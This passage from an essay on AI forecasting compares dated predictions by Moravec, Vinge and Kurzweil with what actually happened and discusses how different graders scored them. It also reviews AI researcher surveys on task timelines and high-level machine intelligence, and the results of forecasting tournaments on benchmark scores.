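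By the time the project ended in 1992, its engineers had built working parallel computers and largely met the plan's hardware goals. But the plan rested on the mistaken assumption that fast inference would produce understanding, and they had not built machines that could converse or translate as intended. Few companies wanted the special hardware because ordinary workstations had become fast enough.

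Hans Moravec made a similar mistake in *Mind Children* (1988), though with more careful arithmetic. He knew roughly how much computing a robot needed to do what the human retina does, such as detecting edges and movement. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got about ten trillion operations a second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030.

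Moravec's forecast of computing power was good, even a little cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that passed ten trillion operations a second, for about $5 million, and graphics cards costing under $1,000 passed that speed well before 2020. But linking the Apple computers did not make them any more humanlike. Moravec had assumed that suitable software would follow within a few years once the hardware was cheap enough.

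Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also based his forecast on hardware growth. In a 1993 essay he wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Because AI enthusiasts were notorious for always predicting success in thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. The thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, and on an ordinary reading that prediction was too early, although "the means" leaves some room for argument.

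Moravec and Vinge roughly agreed about dates, but Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's descendants, while Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result.

### Kurzweil's own scoring

Kurzweil has left the largest record of dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and at least four sets of graders have assessed parts of it.

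Kurzweil was the first to grade his predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and rated 127 of them, or 86 percent, as correct. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true in the next year or two. Of the remaining 20, he called 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Kurzweil had some financial reason to want a good score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes the businesses that depend on his credibility as a forecaster, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course.

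Kurzweil defends the term "essentially correct" by arguing that his critics said his predictions were off by decades or centuries, or would never come true, not that they were off by a few years. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029, losing him his bet with Mitch Kapor, but passes it in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose view of the future would then have been right.

Kurzweil predicted that the top supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. IBM was building such a machine for 2012, and the fastest one running in 2010 had about an eighth of that speed. The forecast was three years too early. His growth rate was roughly right, which is relevant to judging his general outlook but is a poor reason to mark the forecast correct.

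### Other people's scoring

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports grades from people with less at stake. Armstrong split the same chapter into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false, and he told them to accept anything that had come true by 2011. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, at 30 and 57 percent.

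In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. This time only about 24 percent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and half were "false". Five statements were judged false by every volunteer who rated them, and all five concerned virtual reality or virtual touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

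Luu was harsher still, passing four predictions out of 59, or 7 percent.

| Grader | Statements | Due | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Volunteering-website group | 172 | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |
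| Luu | 59 | 1985 to 2019 | 7% | Left out | 93% |

Luu's 7 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent are scores for different lists of predictions. Luu graded a list from Wikipedia that an associate of Kurzweil's had cited in support of the 86 percent figure. About 40 of its entries were predictions for 2019, which were not due when Kurzweil scored himself in 2010. In a later article, Luu mistakenly wrote that Kurzweil scored 7 percent on the "exact predictions" he was supposed to have got 86 percent right. However, Luu also marked nearly all the predictions for 2009 as wrong, so the two would still disagree if they used the same list.

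One prediction shows why Kurzweil's and Luu's grades differ. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers with a high-resolution display would range in size from "rings and pins and credit cards" up to a thin book. He marked this essentially correct, citing book-sized computers, a computer worn on the wrist, and the iPod nano, which was not much bigger than a credit card and which people clipped to their clothes. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed and Kurzweil had written "and", not "or".

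Kurzweil and Luu agreed about most of the facts, since neither claimed that people in 2009 wore rings with high-resolution screens. But Kurzweil read the sentence as describing a trend towards small wearable computers, counted the iPod as a computer, and gave credit for coming close. Luu read it as a list in which every item had to be true, and worked from Wikipedia's paraphrase, which leaves out the display. As worded in the book, the forecast was too early, but a reader in 1999 would have learned from it, correctly, that computers would shrink and move onto the body.

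Graders can also change a score by dividing the text differently. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves as separate statements gives Kurzweil 50 percent, all of it for predicting that local roads would stay the same. Luu's rule against partial credit can instead lower a score. Kurzweil said that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019. Only neural networks were, and Luu gave him no credit, even though they were the more important of the two.

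Luu also objects that Armstrong reported percentages of all ratings, which differ from percentages of statements because volunteers could skip some. When Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement, only three of the 105 for 2019 came out as "true", while 32 came out as "false". The objection has some force for the 2009 predictions, because most volunteers rated only part of the list. It matters less for 2019, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated everything and leaving out the four who skipped around made almost no difference. An average close to "true" or "false" also requires near-unanimity among dozens of people, so Luu's figures count only the undisputed successes and failures.

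Kurzweil's score for 2009 is therefore probably between 30 and 42 percent if graders give credit for being nearly right, and lower if they don't. Nobody has established how hard the predictions were, so it is unclear whether that score is good. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, arguing that even 30 percent is far better than chance for statements this specific. Luu replied to this kind of defence that the successes were mostly dull predictions, such as that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used. A forecaster who makes both safe and wild predictions shouldn't get credit for boldness when only the safe ones come true.

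Kurzweil's central idea is that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially, whatever the technology, and that each generation of tools speeds up development of the next. This worked well for predicting computing power and chess, but failed when he assumed that products and habits would change as quickly. For example, he predicted that household robots would be ubiquitous and reliable by 2019, and they were not. A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology more than changes in software. Several of his predictions about speech recognition and translation came true only shortly before 2019, and extending the methods of 1999 would not have suggested them.

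Luu found that Kurzweil also rounded his evidence in favor of his theory. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Luu also recalls that when Kurzweil was predicting that growth in computing would accelerate, undergraduate classes were already teaching that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

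### What the critics got right

Dreyfus was wrong about chess, but his other objections held up for decades. In 1965 he argued that people understand an ambiguous sentence by knowing the situation, that they recognise objects without following rules they could state, and that programs had neither ability. He also noticed that the field repeatedly went from an early success to large claims, unexpected difficulties and then disappointment.

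Programs of the next twenty years were brittle. They worked on the cases their designers had foreseen and failed absurdly on others. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, could follow an instruction to pick up a big red block, but only in a simulated world of blocks. Shakey, a robot at Stanford Research Institute, could barely get down a straight corridor, according to a historian cited by Muehlhauser, while *Life* magazine reported that it could explore the moon for months on its own. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat warned that a medical program, asked about a rusty old car, might diagnose measles. In 1984 he began entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and his team was still adding them decades later.

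Some builders saw the problem too. By 1978 McCarthy was saying that domestic robots were five to 500 years away, an honest estimate but impossible to score. In *Mind Children*, which also gave the 2010 date, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers at an adult level and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Dreyfus went wrong when he went beyond describing what programs lacked and predicted limits on what they could ever do. In 1965 he concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers should look beyond digital computers. In 1992, in a new edition of his book titled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they shared much of our brains, bodies and needs.

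In the 2010s, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines by asking them what "they" refers to in sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Answering takes some knowledge of councilmen and demonstrators. The best program at a 2016 contest got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, neural networks trained on large amounts of text, with no body and no hand-entered facts, got about 90 percent right.

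Hofstadter remained a skeptic longer than most. In June 2022 he published examples of absurd answers from GPT-3, then one of the best-known language models, and said that it had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he told an interviewer that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He had always accepted that machines might in principle match human intelligence, but had thought this too far off to worry about. By 2023 he expected them to surpass people soon, and he was frightened. Few prominent skeptics have admitted so openly that they misjudged the pace of progress.

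### Which way each field erred

The table lists the main predictions in the common form. A claim that something would never happen counts as too late if it happened.

| Who | Field | Date made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Symbolic AI | 1957 | Computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | 1997 | Too early |
| Dreyfus | Philosophy | 1965 | Digital computers may be near their limits | None | They kept improving | Too vague to score |
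| Levy | Chess | 1968 | No program will beat him within ten years | 1978 | He won in 1978 | Right |
| Hofstadter | Cognitive science | 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Never | 1997 | Too late |
| Fifth Generation planners | Computer engineering | 1981–82 | Machines that converse, translate and interpret pictures | 1992 | Not by then | Too early |
| Kasparov | Chess | 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000 | 2000 | 1988 | Too late |
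| Moravec | Robotics | 1988 | Supercomputer with the brain's computing power | 2010 | About 2003, on his estimate | Right |
| Moravec | Robotics | 1988 | Humanlike performance from that computer | 2010 | Not by then | Too early |
| Kurzweil | Futurism | 1990 | Computer will beat the world chess champion | 1998 or 2000 | 1997 | Right |
| Vinge | Mathematics, fiction | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Not yet | Unresolved |
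| Hut | Astrophysics | 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years until a computer wins at Go | About 2097 | 2016 | Too late |
| Kurzweil | Futurism | 1999 | Computers with sharp displays, from ring-sized to book-sized | 2009 | Not in all sizes | Too early |
| Kurzweil | Futurism | 1999 | Household robots ubiquitous and reliable | 2019 | Not by then | Too early |
| Coulom | Go programming | 2014 | Maybe ten years until a program beats top players at Go | 2024 | 2016 | Too late |
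| Bostrom | Philosophy | 2014 | The same, if the trend continues | 2024 | 2016 | Too late |

Futurists, roboticists and the builders of general-purpose AI mostly expected advances too early, while the cognitive scientist, the astrophysicist and the philosopher who named a date expected them too late. But these groups were mostly forecasting different things. Every miss about chess or Go after 1957 was too late, and every miss about general abilities, gadgets or robots was too early. Only Kurzweil made both kinds of forecast, and he was right about chess and too early about the rest. The subject of a forecast may therefore explain the direction of error better than the forecaster's field does.

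Luu offers some evidence that knowing a field helps people make predictions about it. In 2004 Steve Yegge, a software engineer who worked at Amazon and then Google, made nine gradable predictions about computing, and Luu judged half of them correct. That year Yegge also foresaw how heavily Google would invest in machine learning. The evidence is limited because most of his predictions covered only the next five to ten years, and because Luu picked him from memory as someone who had been right.

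Everyone in the table is there because their predictions are well known. Simon's and Hofstadter's are famous partly because they were wrong, and Kurzweil's partly because he often publicizes the ones he got right. A chess programmer who said in 1985 that the world champion would lose to a computer in about twelve years would have been more accurate than almost anyone listed, but that prediction would be much harder to find.

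## What surveys of AI researchers expected, and when it happened

Surveys record hundreds of researchers' answers to the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, so they don't depend on which predictions became famous. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Respondents tended to expect advances in robotics too early, and they expected AI to do advanced mathematics decades later than it did.

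### Who answered, and what the questions were

The survey goes to people who have recently published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022, the organisers invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 352 and 738 replies. In 2023, they added four more venues, invited about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies. The December 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the survey's full results came out in 2026.

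About 15 percent of the people invited in 2023 took part. A low response rate can bias the results if people with unusual views are more likely to answer. To reduce this risk, the organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end.

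Most of the timing questions concern specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. There were 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible before anyone has done it, so a public demonstration may come somewhat later than the date the survey asked about. In 2023 each respondent estimated dates for four tasks, which produced about 250 answers per task, compared with between 24 and 52 in 2016.

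For the timing questions, half the respondents give the years by which a task will have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each respondent therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

### From three points to one curve

The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability rises from 0 to 100 percent over time. Then they take the average of everyone's probabilities for each year:

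F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability on person i's curve that the task will be feasible by year t. The survey's headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50 percent.

Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the average estimate of the time until a 50 percent chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

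Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, because one extreme answer can shift the average a lot. If three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 2, 10 and 90 percent, the average is 34 percent, although two of the three think the event very unlikely. Adamczewski prefers the median, which is 10 percent in this case, but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

The individual curves also often cannot pass through all three points, because they are gamma distributions, which have only two parameters. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves made little difference to the combined results.

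### Twelve tasks from the 2016 list

The 2016 forecasts have had the longest time to succeed or fail. Grace and colleagues published them in 2018 in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The table below compares twelve of them with what happened. A forecast counts as right if it was within a year of the event, because the definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work.

| Task | Forecast year (50% chance) | What happened | Verdict |
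|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | People still beat the best programs in 2019 | Too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019 | Right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | A fast research robot took about two minutes per garment in 2022 | Too early |
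| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, but not above the very best, and did not work from video | Too early (disputed) |
| Assemble any Lego set from the instructions | 2024 | No robot could do this by then | Too early |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote short programs from descriptions in 2021 | Too late (disputed) |
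| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard games in March 2020 | Too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by early 2023 | Too late |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | In a 2025 test, 97% of listeners failed to tell AI tracks from human ones | Too late (disputed) |
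| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | No public demonstration | Unresolved |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best person scored 90 | Too late |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026 | Too late (disputed) |

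Six of the forecasts were too late, four were too early and one was right. This count exaggerates the lateness because forecasts for dates after 2026 cannot yet have proved too early. Of the eight forecasts for dates up to 2026, four were too early, three were too late and one was right, so the respondents were not generally slow to expect progress.

Whether researchers' forecasts were too early or too late depended on the kind of task. They expected four tasks too early. Two of these, laundry and Lego, need a robot that can handle objects, and the other two are video games. One of the games, StarCraft, is debatable because DeepMind stopped working on it after 2019. The survey's definition requires only that a well-funded lab could have done the task, and such a lab might have been able to beat the best players from video by 2022, but nobody showed that it could. Nearly all the forecasts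 that were too late were about writing, music or mathematics.

Some disputed verdicts depend on the survey's exact wording. The Python question was about a program that could write a sorting algorithm when given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of the algorithm at work. Codex usually worked from a plain description, so a strict judge might date the milestone to the stronger models of 2023 and call the forecast right. In the listening test commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, ordinary listeners heard AI-generated and human-made tracks, whereas the survey's example was experienced fans trying to spot a fake Taylor Swift song.

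The evidence for essays is better. In a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers gave higher marks to essays by ChatGPT than to essays by high-school students. Those were argumentative essays rather than history essays, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essay questions.

### Later dates, just before ChatGPT

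Researchers' forecasts mostly moved in the wrong direction between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though the events they were predicting were closer. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the two surveys and found that 15 had later predicted dates in 2022. Respondents answered the 2022 survey between June and early August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Python code is the clearest case. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to be able to write it by 2024. Those in the 2022 survey expected this by about 2027, even though GitHub had begun selling Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, to the general public in June 2022. By the 2023 survey, millions of people had watched a chatbot write Python, but respondents moved the date only to about 2025.

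These respondents may have misjudged what AI could already do, rather than how fast it would improve. The organisers kept every task from the 2016 list, including any they thought AI had already done, so a well-informed person could have answered "now". Machine-learning researchers specialise, and one who works on image recognition may not closely follow programs that write code. Alternatively, some may have set a higher standard for "concise, efficient, human-readable" code than the question intended.

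A similar group with six more years of evidence moved most of the dates further from the truth, so some of the 2016 respondents' better forecasts may have been luck rather than foresight.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest miss in the survey series was on unsolved problems in mathematics. The 2023 task list included solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a 50 percent chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050. That was the longest forecast time for any of the 39 tasks, followed by 22 years for proving theorems that top journals would publish.

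In the survey a year later, in December 2024, researchers' median date was about 2054, four years later than before, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The change may mean little, since surveys vary and the date can depend on how the answers are combined. But the respondents clearly did not think a solution was getting much closer.

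On September 8, 2026, 21 months after that survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must always stay smooth. The computer-checked proof shows that it need not: under a smooth outside force, the equations can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Live Science* (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

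The official problem statement allows an outside force, so the proof meets it. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof without an outside force, which relied heavily on AI. Buckmaster disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves for the September result, but that does not affect the survey question, because AI did much of the work in both cases. That same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the seven problems.

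The December 2024 respondents expected a wait of about 30 years, roughly 17 times as long as the actual one. People give later dates, sometimes twice as far away, when a survey asks how likely an event is by certain years than when it asks for the year by which the event reaches a certain probability. That effect is too small to explain the error, because halving the expected wait would still give a date of about 2039, 13 years too late.

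The researchers considered an early solution unlikely but not impossible. But in the same surveys, they also forecast Putnam-level mathematics and publishable theorems decades too late. Although the three errors probably share a cause, together they suggest that researchers badly misjudged how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

Survey respondents predicted the order of the tasks better than the dates. The 2016 respondents expected AI to master the Putnam competition before it could prove publishable theorems, and the 2023 respondents expected it to prove publishable theorems before it solved a Millennium Prize problem. Events followed roughly that order, but the whole sequence took about a year. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad only in July 2025.

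Todd made a similar mistake, giving a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many researchers may have assumed the same, which was reasonable when AI had done well on tests but found few important new proofs.

Other forecasters came closer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast has a much better Brier score of 0.16, but the question was easier, because help from AI was enough and the deadline was more than a decade later than Todd's. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the advance in mathematics. When Schmidt made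 the forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent AI skeptic, called it "pure fantasy".

### One event, two dates

Newspapers usually report the survey's predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were also asked when every occupation will be fully automatable, a milestone called full automation of labor. Both questions are about what is technically possible, whether or not anyone uses the machines.

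| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, though they should be close together. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would still need a person. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than the people who answered them.

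Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for occupations and tasks differ. The question about occupations first asked people to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or ignored the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Only the question about tasks (HLMI) told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

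Adamczewski used medians to combine the answers to both questions and got a 20 percent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The 2073 date comes from the same survey as 2047 and 2116 and is no better a measure of what researchers believe, but a newspaper that reported it would give readers a very different impression of how soon researchers expect human-level AI.

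Researchers' answers depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, those asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50 percent typically said in 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30 percent. In the combined results, a 50 percent chance was 17 years away under the first form of the question and 34 under the second. Grace and colleagues give both forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

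The HLMI date moved by only one year in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly sixteen months before the 2023 survey. Adding new venues in 2023 does not seem to be the reason, since researchers from the new and old venues held similar views. The most likely cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. But dates for individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

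Before that change, several surveys had produced dates around 2060. Walsh's AI experts gave 2061. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 AI researchers in late 2019, who gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all or almost all human tasks by 2060. The survey by Müller and Bostrom, which included many AGI researchers, had given earlier dates. The agreement around 2060 made the date look more reliable than it was, because people who read the same papers and see the same products can make the same mistakes.

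Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Here too, forecasts for near and distant milestones moved in different directions. As a group, the respondents expected several nearer milestones earlier than before, but they had moved their date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076. Few people answered both times and the 14-year change was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance.

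### Which researchers expected it sooner

Respondents' timelines varied more with where they had studied than with how eminent they were. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Citation count and seniority did not predict timelines in 2016.

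It is too early to say which region was more accurate, because high-level machine intelligence has not arrived. Individual respondents are also hard to score on the tasks, because someone who forecast dates for four tasks, perhaps including laundry and Lego, has too short a record to compare with someone who forecast dates for essays and poker.

In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to respond as researchers in general. Because this group expected HLMI sooner, a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier headline date. It would also have been slightly more worried, because the same group gave higher probabilities of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

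Critics have mostly complained about the opposite bias, that the survey attracts people who worry about AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that the survey's questions promote the idea of AI as an existential threat. Dietterich was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. A small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, although AI Impacts doubts that the figure is so high.

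To test for this bias, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. The medians for researchers in industry and in academia were also at least 5 percent. The headline figure was therefore not the result of worried researchers being more likely to respond. But people who have barely considered a question may say 5 percent to mean "unlikely", so their agreement with everyone else is weak evidence that the number is right.

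Researchers' views on what to do about AI may have shifted further since 2023, when they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, which could explain part of the change.

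## Superforecasters and domain experts on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from Hypermind. The platform pays forecasters for stating probabilities that prove accurate, whereas researchers who answer a survey lose nothing if they are wrong.

### Steinhardt's contest

The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had built, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, given without answer choices. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can tell what is happening in a short video. The fourth benchmark measures how often a program correctly labels small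 pictures that an attacker has subtly altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

In the abstract of a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) wrote that progress on MATH was "much faster than predicted". The best score was 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52 percent in June 2025. Google's model Minerva nearly reached that score three years early. The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. They overestimated progress only on the benchmark that used deliberately altered images, which worried Steinhardt because resisting an attacker is a safety property.

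Google published Minerva's result on June 30, 2022, the day the questions closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked much better, but the forecast of 21 percent for 2023 would still have been too low.

Low effort and software limits may not fully explain the Hypermind forecasts. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 people and four deadlines, or about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, whose members could enter any range they liked. They gave about a three-in-four chance that the best score would still be below 50 percent in 2026.

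Machine-learning researchers might have done even worse. Steinhardt had been astonished that the forecasters expected a score as high as 52 percent on MATH by 2025, and when his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond existing models. He guessed that the typical researcher would have predicted less progress than he did, but he could not check because nobody had recorded such predictions.

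He therefore registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they held up well. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6 percent fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score. The MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but were far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

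Sarma and colleagues say that in the second year machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The evidence for the researchers' improvement is limited to Steinhardt's own two forecasts and those of the AI experts in another tournament, whose questions were about 2024, not 2023. Steinhardt could not yet compare the 2024 forecasts with the outcome, so he compared them with what the Metaculus crowd expected in August 2023. If the superforecasters and AI experts had set their ranges well, the crowd should have given about a 5 percent chance to a score above each group's 95th percentile.

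| Chance of beating the group's 95th percentile in 2024, according to Metaculus | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

Both groups underestimated progress on this measure, superforecasters more than experts. A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought experts were the worse forecasters. He suspected that he had been judging them by hallway remarks, and that people think harder when they have to write down a number and could earn something from it. He also noted that the experts who register forecasts may be the ones most likely to be right.

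The forecasters had predicted a score of 52 percent on MATH by June 30, 2025, the original contest's last deadline. Grok 4, a model released that July, scored 96.2 percent on a 500-problem version of the test, according to Vals AI's *MATH 500*. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because their scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

### A tournament about the end of the world

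The AI experts in Steinhardt's comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change one another's minds, and whether accuracy over a few years could show whose views about the rest of the century deserved more trust.

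The participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and forecast again. In the fourth stage, participants read another team's arguments and gave their final forecasts.

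Accuracy is difficult to reward when the question is about 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The idea is that someone who expects the others to reason well should do best by working out the right answer, but the method also rewards guessing the popular answer. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

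Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the design was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction and bring the two groups' views together, but the groups did not converge. By Hadshar's figures in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread in superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 percent over the tournament's four months of argument, while the spread in AI experts' dates grew by 35 percent.

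Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. Another participant thought comment threads were a poor place to change anyone's mind on such complicated questions.

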